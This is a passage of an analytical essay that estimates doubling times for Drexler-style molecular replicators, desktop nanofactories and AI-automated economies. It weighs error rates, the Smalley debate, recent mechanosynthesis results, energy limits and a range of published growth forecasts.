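Drexler's size estimate looks safer. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* describes a jointed arm of about 4 million atoms, not counting its base, controls and power supply. That is four times Drexler's figure for an arm, but the margin in his estimate easily covers the difference.

One replicator working alone would make 36 copies in ten hours. If every copy also made copies, there would be 2³⁶ replicators, or more than 68 billion. Drexler added that the replicators would together weigh a ton in less than a day. A replicator made of a billion carbon atoms would weigh 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kg, so reaching a ton would take about 65 doublings, or 18 hours. The next doubling would use at least another ton of prepared chemicals in 17 minutes.

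Freitas and Merkle also use a copying time of about 1,000 seconds when they argue that tiny replicators would be commercially attractive. A millionfold increase takes 20 doublings. They give the total as 200,000 seconds, or about 2.5 days, but 20 doublings at 1,000 seconds each take 20,000 seconds, or 5.6 hours. Their total would require a copying time of 10,000 seconds.

They do not claim that every molecular replicator would be this fast. Their chart includes an assembler they designed, which would have to copy itself at least a thousand times as fast to match the trend for living things of the same weight. They still expect it to copy itself at least ten times as fast as ordinary industrial machinery.

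### From free replicators to desktop factories

In *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler replaced the free-floating replicator with a factory that would fit on a desk. Freitas and Merkle describe a system of about 1 kg that makes a product of about 1 kg in an hour from a solution of small organic molecules. If the factory could make all its own parts, it could copy itself in about an hour.

A kilogram of carbon contains 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. Placing them all in an hour would take about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ arms, each placing a million atoms a second. At 4 million atoms each, those arms would together weigh only about a gram.

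The rest of the factory moves molecules and joins small blocks into larger ones. Drexler's design has ten stages, and the machines get larger and slower at each stage. If each stage took ten times as long as the one before, the last would account for 90% of the total time, and the speed of the smallest arms would hardly affect it.

A factory takes longer to copy itself than a free replicator, but it starts with far more material:

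| | Free replicator | Desktop factory |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kg | 1 kg |
| Copying time | 17 minutes | 1 hour |
| Time for a millionfold increase | 5.6 hours | 20 hours |
| Time to reach 1,000 tons | 21 hours | 20 hours |

The factory can also use slower arms, because many of them can share one computer. A replicator with a billion atoms and a single working arm has to place a million atoms a second to copy itself in 1,000 seconds. In a factory with ten million atoms for every arm, each arm would have to place only 10,000 atoms a second to finish in the same time, if joining the blocks took no extra time.

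Neither calculation includes the industry that supplies the chemicals and power. The computer scientist Nick Szabo argues that bacteria copy themselves quickly only because other organisms feed them, and that a replicator able to live on simpler inputs would probably be slower. He suggests lichen as the simplest self-sufficient replicator. Fast-growing cyanobacteria are a strong counterexample because they do not need other organisms to feed them. But a desktop factory would probably copy itself more slowly if it had to make its own feedstock, as bacteria do without a rich broth.

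### How few errors a replicator can make

Drexler expected assemblers to make about one error in a trillion placements. Suppose a replicator has n atoms, each placement fails with probability e, and a single error ruins the copy. The share of copies that work is then

p = (1 − e)ⁿ.

Each cycle multiplies the number of working replicators by 1 + p, so the doubling time is the copying time multiplied by ln 2 / ln(1 + p). The table applies this formula to a billion atoms and a copying time of 1,000 seconds.

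| Errors per placement | Share of copies that work | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a trillion | 99.9% | 17 minutes |
| 1 in 10 billion | 90% | 18 minutes |
| 1 in a billion | 37% | 37 minutes |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.005% | 6 months |

Growth nearly stops once each copy contains about ten errors, but Drexler's error rate is well below that level. He also planned to include spare parts and discard faulty blocks before using them, so his factory could tolerate more errors than the table suggests.

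### Smalley's fingers

The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize, argued in the 2001 Scientific American article *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* that Drexler's tiny robots would never arrive.

Smalley calculated that a single assembler placing a billion atoms a second, a thousand times Drexler's rate, would take 19 million years to place 6 × 10²³ atoms, or about 30 grams of product in his example. One assembler would therefore be useless by itself, which is a good reason to want assemblers that copy themselves. At the same speed, an assembler made of a billion atoms could copy itself in one second, and a minute of doubling would produce about 10¹⁸ assemblers. Together they could make the 30 grams in under a millisecond.

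His main objections concerned chemistry, and Freitas and Merkle quote and answer both:

- Fat fingers: five to 15 atoms take part in an ordinary reaction, within a space about a nanometre across. Controlling them all would take many manipulators, and there is no room for so many.
- Sticky fingers: the atom being moved would stick to the manipulator, which often couldn't release it in the right place.

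In reply to the first objection, Freitas and Merkle say that many reactions involve only two molecules. One molecule can sit on a surface while a single tool brings the other to it, as researchers had already done with a microscope tip. Chemists could also make parts of 10 to 100 atoms in bulk and leave only the final assembly to the machines. In reply to the stickiness objection, they argue that a designer needs only some reactions that work and can avoid those that don't. Ribosomes join amino acids in a programmed order without either problem.

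*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presents the letters in which the two men then debated this. Drexler said that his assemblers, like enzymes and ribosomes, had no such fingers. Smalley answered that enzymes work only in water, and that chemistry in water can't produce steel, silicon crystals or most other materials of modern technology. He asked what chemistry the assemblers would use if they worked without water.

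Drexler proposed "machine-phase" chemistry, in which conveyors and arms would bring molecules together and keep them away from everything they should not react with. He wrote that well-chosen reactions could run about a million times a second, as reliably as the switches in a computer. If a reaction gave the wrong product, engineers would change the positions or the molecules, or build something else.

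Smalley agreed that pushing two molecules together would make them react, but thought they would usually react in the wrong way and that very few reactions would work reliably. He thought guiding a reaction properly would take a large, shaped group of atoms around it, much like an enzyme, and that this group would need a liquid to work in.

Smalley's claim about water was too broad. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review of American nanotechnology research, notes that the proteins that produce oxygen in photosynthesis don't work in a watery environment. Smalley's point about the length of the list was harder to dismiss, because Drexler relied on theory and could not cite a working set of reactions.

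### Heat and sticky surfaces

The physicist Richard Jones, who wrote *Soft Machines*, objects to the hard, gear-like machinery in Drexler's designs. At the nanometre scale, heat keeps everything shaking and surfaces attract each other strongly. Cells use both effects to fold their soft proteins and join them together in water. Jones doubts that miniature rigid machines would work as well under these conditions. *A Hands-on Introduction to Nanoscience*, an online course, cites his work and warns that rotating parts might seize up within seconds.

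Freitas and Merkle answer the general objection about heat by pointing out that the molecular machines in cells work despite it. This is a weak reply to Jones, since he argues that cells succeed because their machines are soft. Drexler's own answer is to make the arms short, thick and stiff. The typical distance that heat moves the tip of an arm is

√(kT / stiffness),

where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre wanders by about 0.02 nanometres. Neighbouring atoms in diamond are 0.15 nanometres apart, and random shaking would push the tip that far off target less than once in a trillion tries. An arm a hundred times less stiff would wander by 0.2 nanometres and miss constantly. Stiffness can therefore deal with errors of position, but not with a fragment that arrives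 in the right place and reacts in the wrong way.

Friction is harder to calculate. Richard Feynman warned in 1959 that small parts would stick together. Freitas and Merkle report that a model car the size of a grain of rice showed wear after about 2,000 seconds of running, and that a tiny drop of lubricant made it seize. Some silicon micromotors ran for more than 300 million revolutions with very little wear, but at a million revolutions a second, that would take only five minutes. These motors were also far larger than an assembler, and their surfaces were much rougher than the atomically smooth ones Drexler planned.

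### The 2006 review

The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, held a workshop on molecular manufacturing in 2005. Its committee found no fundamental physical barrier to making patterns as small as single atoms, but saw a "vast gulf" between slow laboratory experiments and mass production. If the smallest features factories can make kept halving every five years, industry would reach the atomic scale around 2046.

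The committee wrote that molecular machines would need very high speed, very few errors and almost perfect energy efficiency to make large objects. It acknowledged technical arguments that the machines could achieve all three, but concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict which reactions would work, how fast the machines would run or how often they would fail.

Those quantities determine the copying time, so the review neither confirms nor refutes the figure of 1,000 seconds. The committee recommended funding experiments that could test the theory. Freitas and Merkle had been more confident in 2004. They suggested that the first assembler or molecular factory might arrive between 2015 and 2019, by analogy with the 45 years it took to automate simple self-copying devices.

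### Atoms placed in the laboratory

Nobody had built an assembler by then, but researchers can now build small structures by mechanosynthesis. The main results come from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company, with Freitas and Merkle among the co-authors.

A scanning tunnelling microscope normally moves a sharp tip over a surface and measures a small electric current between them. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) reversed this arrangement, using tall molecules standing on a surface as the tips and building on the flat end of a silicon chip above them. The molecules both produce the image and carry the atoms.

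Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used this method to place carbon atoms in pairs at 4 kelvin, close to absolute zero. Each placement has several steps:

1. A voltage pulse removes two hydrogen atoms from the chip, which leaves two reactive spots.
2. Away from the building site, a higher voltage removes an iodine atom that caps the carbon pair on the tool molecule.
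3. The researchers switch off the voltage and bring the chip and the tool together, 0.05 nanometres closer at each attempt, with a new image after every attempt.
4. The carbon bonds to the silicon. When the tool pulls back, its own bond to the carbon breaks and the pair stays on the chip.

The last step answers the sticky-fingers objection for this reaction. It worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. The researchers also placed pairs side by side and added new pairs to existing ones to make four-carbon chains:

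| Placement | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single pair | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Second pair beside the first | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extending one pair to a chain | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extending the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84% |

At these rates, all four steps succeed in a row about 70% of the time, producing a pattern of eight carbon atoms. The largest pattern, an X, contains 18. Across all 351 attempts, 7% failed. Drexler expected one in a trillion to fail, so the error rate would have to fall by a factor of almost 70 billion to match his figure.

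Smalley's concern about unwanted reactions also had some basis. On bare silicon without prepared sites, the same carbon pairs form many different products, so success depends on preparing the site as well as on the tool. But the list of working reactions is growing. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026), also from CBN, reports adding carbon atoms to clean silicon and removing silicon atoms from it.

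The assumed speed is also far beyond current methods. One placement a minute would probably be optimistic for a method that needs a new image at every step of the approach. The table shows how long a single tool would take to place a billion atoms at this and other rates. The second row uses a prediction that Freitas, Merkle and two colleagues made in 2004 for an early tool, whose speed depended on how quickly it could be reloaded. The third row assumes about 15 atoms per amino acid.

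| Tool | Atoms per second | Time for a billion atoms |
|---|---|---|
| One carbon pair a minute | 0.03 | 950 years |
| One carbon pair a second | 2 | 16 years |
| Ribosome, 20 amino acids a second | 300 | 39 days |
| Drexler's arm | 1 million | 17 minutes |

The first and last rows differ by a factor of 30 million. A replicator doesn't have to make up the whole difference, because it could run many tools at once, as a cell does with many thousands of ribosomes. But today's experiments are not close to copying even one of their tools. Each transfer uses up a molecule that chemists made beforehand, and the microscope, the cooling system and the silicon chip all come from ordinary factories.

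### The energy limit

Fast copying also needs a great deal of power. If a kilogram of molecular machinery took 13 megajoules to make, as much as a kilogram of steel, copying it in 1,000 seconds would take 13 kilowatts. That is about 13 times the power released by a kilogram of the fastest-growing bacteria. Freitas and Merkle accept that molecular replicators could copy themselves faster than living things only by using more power per kilogram.

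Sunlight can't supply that much power to a growing stock of machines. Binder's thin solar film averages 40 watts per square metre, so each kilogram of machinery would need 325 square metres of film, weighing about 32 kg. To double every 1,000 seconds, the whole system would need an energy payback time of 24 minutes, but the film alone has a payback time of 1.2 days.

Binder also considers molecular manufacturing. Molecular batteries would still depend on the strength of chemical bonds, and power lines would still lose energy to resistance. An economy that stored power overnight and sent it across a country would therefore still take weeks to double, no matter how it built its equipment.

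If the machines did all their work beside the panels and in daylight, the main limit would be the thickness of the panels. On energy grounds, Binder can't rule out such a system doubling in several days, which is close to the days or weeks that Forethought suggests as the ultimate doubling time. Even if every material took only the minimum energy that chemistry allows, his simplest system would need 0.4 days to generate the energy used to make it. Generating the energy to make just the film's two light-absorbing layers would take about two hours if they needed as much energy as they do today.

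Replicators could grow faster for a while on stored fuel, as bacteria do in broth. But at 13 kilowatts per kilogram, 1.4 million tons of them would use 18 terawatts, roughly as much power as the world uses now. Starting from 1,000 tons and doubling every 1,000 seconds, they would reach that mass in about three hours.

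## Why estimates range from weeks to years

Binder expects the energy output of an automated American economy to take four to five years to double for the first time. That is more than 100,000 times as long as the 17 minutes Drexler calculated for a molecular assembler. Most other estimates fall between about a week and two years.

Some well-known figures come from interviews, scenarios and models. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* (2024), Shulman, an independent researcher, imagines a country whose robots in space double in number every month. After a year it would have 4,096 times its original amount of equipment, and rivals might never catch up. He uses the monthly doubling to show how much a head start could matter, and doesn't derive it from production data.

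AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, suggests that a robot economy run by superintelligent AI could copy itself in less than a year, and eventually in weeks. The first figure is based on how quickly a car factory makes its own weight in cars, and the second on how fast plants and insects multiply. Epoch AI's growth model, also from 2025, links spending on AI computing to the share of tasks that AI can do and to total output. *The AI Industrial Explosion* lists this model among the estimates that roughly agree with a one-year doubling.

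In the table, a bound is the fastest growth the assumptions allow, and a forecast is the growth the author expects once machines do all the work.

| Method and source | What doubles | Technology | Share reinvested | Kind | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changeover from today's economy: *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, 2026 | US energy output, first time | 2017 methods | About half | Forecast | 4–5 years |
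| Self-replicating factory: Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982 | A 100-ton lunar factory | Automated 1980s industry | All | Design target | 2 calendar years |
| Growth theory: Hanson, 2001 | Output | Ever cheaper computers | Investors decide | Forecast | 18 months |
| Input-output tables, with consumption: *The AI Industrial Explosion*, 2026 | All industries | 2017 methods | 51–60% | Forecast | 1.2–2.2 years |
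| Input-output tables: *The AI Industrial Explosion*, 2026 | All industries | 2017 methods | All | Bound | 9–14 months |
| Input-output tables, newest estimate: Binder, August 2026 | Physical output | 2017 methods | All, or half | Bound, or example | About 1 year, or 20 months |
| Growth model: Epoch AI, 2025 | Output | Automation spreads over time | Set by the model | Forecast | About 1 year |
| Capital-to-output ratio: Forethought, 2025 | Manufacturing capital | Today's, with AI managers | All | Forecast | 1 year or less |
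| Robot prices: Forethought, 2025 | Robots and their factories | Today's | All | Forecast | 1 year or less |
| Scenario: AI 2027, 2025 | Robot economy | Designed by superintelligent AI | Not given | Forecast | Under a year, later weeks |
| Production redesigned for cheap labour: *The AI Industrial Explosion*, 2026 | All industries | Existing and older methods | All | Bound | 4–8 months |
| Miniature machine shop: Carl Feynman, 2024 | Autofacs, with parts supplied | Small machine tools | All | Forecast | 5 weeks |
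| Interview: 80,000 Hours, 2024 | Equipment in space | Advanced robots | Not given | Illustration | 1 month |
| Factory output and history: Hanson, 2016 | World output | Emulated brains | Not given | Forecast | A few weeks |
| Energy payback time: *The AI Industrial Explosion*, 2026 | Power supply and its factories | Redesigned solar power | All | Bound | 9–23 days |
| Living things: Forethought, 2025 | Robots | Best possible | All | Bound | Days or weeks |
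| Molecular manufacturing: Drexler, 1986 | A single assembler | Molecular machines | All | Design estimate | 17 minutes |

### The size of each difference

Most of the gap between estimates comes from a few assumptions, and the effect of each can be measured by changing it while holding the others fixed. The last two rows use simplified examples, so they are less reliable than the rest.

| Assumption | Slower case | Faster case | Ratio |
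|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy, or payback time of a robot alone | 11 months | 6 weeks | 8 |
| First doubling, or third | 2.4 years | 1.1 years | 2.2 |
| 2017 methods, or methods suited to cheap labour | 12 months | 6.5 months | 1.9 |
| Today's solar farms, or redesigned solar power | 13 months | 13 days | 30 |
| Present running hours, or round the clock | 1.2 years | 0.55 years | 2.2 |
| Average delays of six months, or none | 14 months | 11 months | 1.4 |
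| Owners consume almost half of output, or nothing | 2.2 years | 1.2 years | 1.8 |
| Long-lasting equipment, or cheaper short-lived equipment | 12 months | 10 months | 1.2 |
| Full-size machine shop, or one a fifth of the size | 26 weeks | 5 weeks | 5 |
| Factory makes all its parts, or imports a twentieth | 2 years | 1 year | 2 |

Together, these ratios can reduce an estimate from years to weeks. An economy at emergency utilisation doubles in 2.2 years if its owners consume almost half its output. If they reinvest everything, it doubles in 1.2 years, and if equipment also runs round the clock, in nine months. Methods suited to cheap labour would shorten the doubling time to between four and five months. If machines a fifth of the size then worked five times as fast, the economy would double in about four weeks, close to Hanson's figure.

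Multiplying the ratios exaggerates the speed because the assumptions interact. Delays, for example, matter more as everything else gets faster. Capital that would double in four weeks with no delay takes about nine weeks if the new capital it makes waits an average of 11 weeks before it starts producing. Many industries also can't shrink the way a lathe can.

Much of the apparent disagreement therefore comes from estimating different things. Binder's results range from nine days to about five years, but they don't contradict one another, because the nine-day figure is for a redesigned power supply and the five-year figure is for the first doubling of today's economy. Forethought similarly estimates about a year for the first robots and days or weeks for the best possible technology.

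Some of the disagreement is about facts. Forethought expects AI direction to raise physical output about tenfold before robots replace manual workers. It assumes that better instructions would double what each worker produces, better organisation would triple what firms produce, and office workers moving into manual jobs would double the workforce. *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that better management would raise manufacturing output from the same inputs by only about 12%. Forethought's tenfold gain looks too high, because it comes mostly from added labour, and twice as many workers can't double the output of a furnace that already runs day and night.

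Nobody knows how much engineers with unlimited money could speed up the production of vehicles, robots and chips. Estimates for miniature factories are even less certain.

### How later doublings could get shorter

An economy that takes a year to double at first might later double in weeks, because producers usually find cheaper methods as they make more of something. If robots and factories take half as much work to make, the same capital stock can grow twice as fast.

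Forethought looked for evidence in studies of how many times an industry's production had to double before its costs halved. Costs halved after 1 to 10 doublings in chemicals, 1 to 2.5 in hardware and 2 to 10 in energy, and after an estimated 3 in the economy as a whole. Computer chips were an exception, needing only 0.2 doublings. The investment firm ARK Invest put the figure for robots at 1 but did not publish its raw data. Forethought used these figures to estimate that the robot stock would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

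If n is that number of doublings, then after m doublings

doubling time = first doubling time × 2^(−m/n).

With n at 3 and a first doubling time of one year, the fourth doubling takes six months and the seventh takes three.

Forethought estimated how many robots the Earth could power. The planet receives about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. If robots used 5% of it and each needed 100 watts, like a human body, there could be 10¹⁴ of them. People had made fewer than 100,000 humanoids at the time, so their number could grow a billionfold, or about 30 doublings.

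This calculation leaves out factories, power plants and other machinery. Forethought warns that if the price of one type of capital fell more slowly than the rest, and nothing could replace that type, it could hold back all the others.

The same learning rates have much less effect when applied to the whole economy, because the economy is already large. The world uses about 18 terawatts, so with 5% of the sunlight the economy could grow only about 550-fold, or nine doublings, unless it used energy more efficiently.

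| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Doubling time after a billionfold growth in robots | Doubling time after a 550-fold growth in the whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than a second | 16 hours |
| 3 | 9 hours | 6 weeks |
| 5 | 6 days | 3.4 months |

In the middle row, the economy's nine doublings take a little over four years if each doubling continues at its starting speed. This supports later doublings that take weeks or months, but not hours. Doubling in hours also conflicts with physical limits, since even Binder's simplest redesigned power supply takes nine days to double.

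Even a small share of slow-improving capital would make the doubling time much longer. Suppose a tenth of the capital stock never became easier to make, while the rest became eight times as easy to make. The doubling time would fall from a year to two and a half months, compared with six weeks if all the capital became eight times as easy to make. The doubling time could never fall below five weeks, however much the rest improved.

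Past cost reductions may also be a poor guide, because many came from saving labour. In American industry since 1947, those savings have required more capital for each unit of output. Engineers might save much more capital if they were trying to, but the industries in Forethought's table don't show how much more.

Learning can also take time. If production doubles in two weeks, engineers have to build the next generation before they can find out which parts fail after six months. AI that learned more from each experiment would reduce this problem.

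Research could also make growth accelerate. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, Shulman described how this might work for computing. Historically, doubling the number of chip researchers brought four or five doublings of computing power. If computers did the research, one of those doublings would offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements, and the others would make the next round faster. He added that any other input the process needed could eventually become a bottleneck.

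### Why economists expect much slower growth

Most economists who have estimated AI's effect on growth expect it to add at most a few percentage points a year. Jones and Tonetti (2026) summarise two forecasts for the next decade in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. Acemoglu (2024) expects AI to raise yearly productivity growth by less than 0.1 percentage points, and Aghion and Bunel (2024) expect 0.7 points. If output would otherwise grow 2% a year, the first would shorten its doubling time from 35 years to about 33, and the second to 26.

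In Jones and Tonetti's model, improving machines take over more tasks and help researchers find new ideas, which speeds up automation. But the tasks that people still do are weak links that hold back total output, which is a reason to expect slow growth over a longer period.

When Jones and Tonetti simulate this model, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the pattern of automation in American business since 1950. If the whole economy instead automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth becomes explosive, but not until around 2060. Both results are preliminary. They measured past automation by asking an AI model which tasks machines had taken over, a step they call heroic.

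Their model allows for a one-year doubling under full automation, since growth explodes once machines take over the last tasks. The dispute is mostly about when that will happen. *The AI Industrial Explosion* argues that anyone who forecasts slow growth is implicitly forecasting that machines will not do everything. Binder accepts that this second forecast may prove correct, but considers it a claim about technology rather than economics.

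This reply is persuasive for the forecasts above. Acemoglu's covers only ten years, and Binder complains that it largely assumes AI stays at its 2023 abilities. But some causes of slow growth are economic or political, such as how much owners reinvest and how quickly companies adopt machines, and these don't depend only on what machines can do.

### Growth when some tasks resist automation

Automation could speed up growth for a while even if people kept some jobs. The table extends Binder's estimate for one task in twenty to other shares of work, assuming that production needs every task in fixed proportions:

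| Share of work that people still do | Largest increase in output | Number of doublings |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 2 times | 1 |
| One fifth | 5 times | 2.3 |
| One twentieth | 20 times | 4.3 |
| One hundredth | 100 times | 6.6 |

Automating half of all work would therefore allow only one doubling, while automating 99% would allow between six and seven. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* similarly accepts that the slowest-improving task determines growth in the long run, but argues that partial automation could still cause very fast growth temporarily.

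The type of work also matters. Binder notes that physical production doesn't depend on whether machines can replace babysitters, singers or lawyers. A machine economy could double its mines and factories every year while people kept doing those jobs.

Gross domestic product (GDP) might grow much more slowly than physical production. As machine-made goods become cheaper, people may spend most of their money on services that they want other people to provide. If machine-made goods are half of spending and their quantity doubles in a year while human services don't grow, GDP rises by about 41%. If machine-made goods are only a tenth of spending, GDP rises by about 7%. A forecast of 7% GDP growth and a forecast of a yearly doubling of factories could then both be right.

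Another objection is that growth should already be speeding up if computers are on the way to replacing workers. Shulman replies in the 80,000 Hours interview that computers have so far done only a small share of tasks, so more computing has brought diminishing returns. Each doubling of computing has raised the computer industry's revenue by only about a fifth of a doubling. He expects the revenue increase to approach a full doubling as AI becomes able to replace people in more jobs. Present growth is therefore weak evidence about a fully automated economy, but it also gives no sign that full automation is close.

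### Whether anyone would want so much output

One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued that as long as people control the economy, it can grow only as fast as they want more things, and asked who would buy a new car every other day. Another reader replied that the owners might want more factories for an arms race or some enormous project. The first reader agreed that this was possible but considered such projects special cases rather than a normal continuation of today's economy.

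Binder expects consumers to have uses for the output of at least the first three doublings, so the objection matters little over that period. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman adds that people spend more on housing and medical care as they get richer. But even a hundredfold increase in output takes fewer than seven doublings, so the objection could matter much more within a decade or so.

People also need money to buy what machines make. One reader feared that wages would fall while the building boom raised the price of energy and raw materials. Shulman is less worried, because governments already redistribute a large share of output, about half in some countries. If output grew a hundredfold and governments kept redistributing the same share, even people without jobs could become far richer.

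Natural resources are another reason for doubt. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that the world doesn't have enough of the resources it now uses to produce 30 times as much. It adds that even 3% growth is hard for a rich country to sustain. Oil would run short well before output reached that level, but solar or nuclear power could replace it, though growth would be slower. A thirtyfold expansion is almost five doublings, so a limit at that size would not slow the first one.

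Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* weighs many of these objections, including that research is getting harder and that machines might never do some tasks. It concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is "plausible but far from certain".
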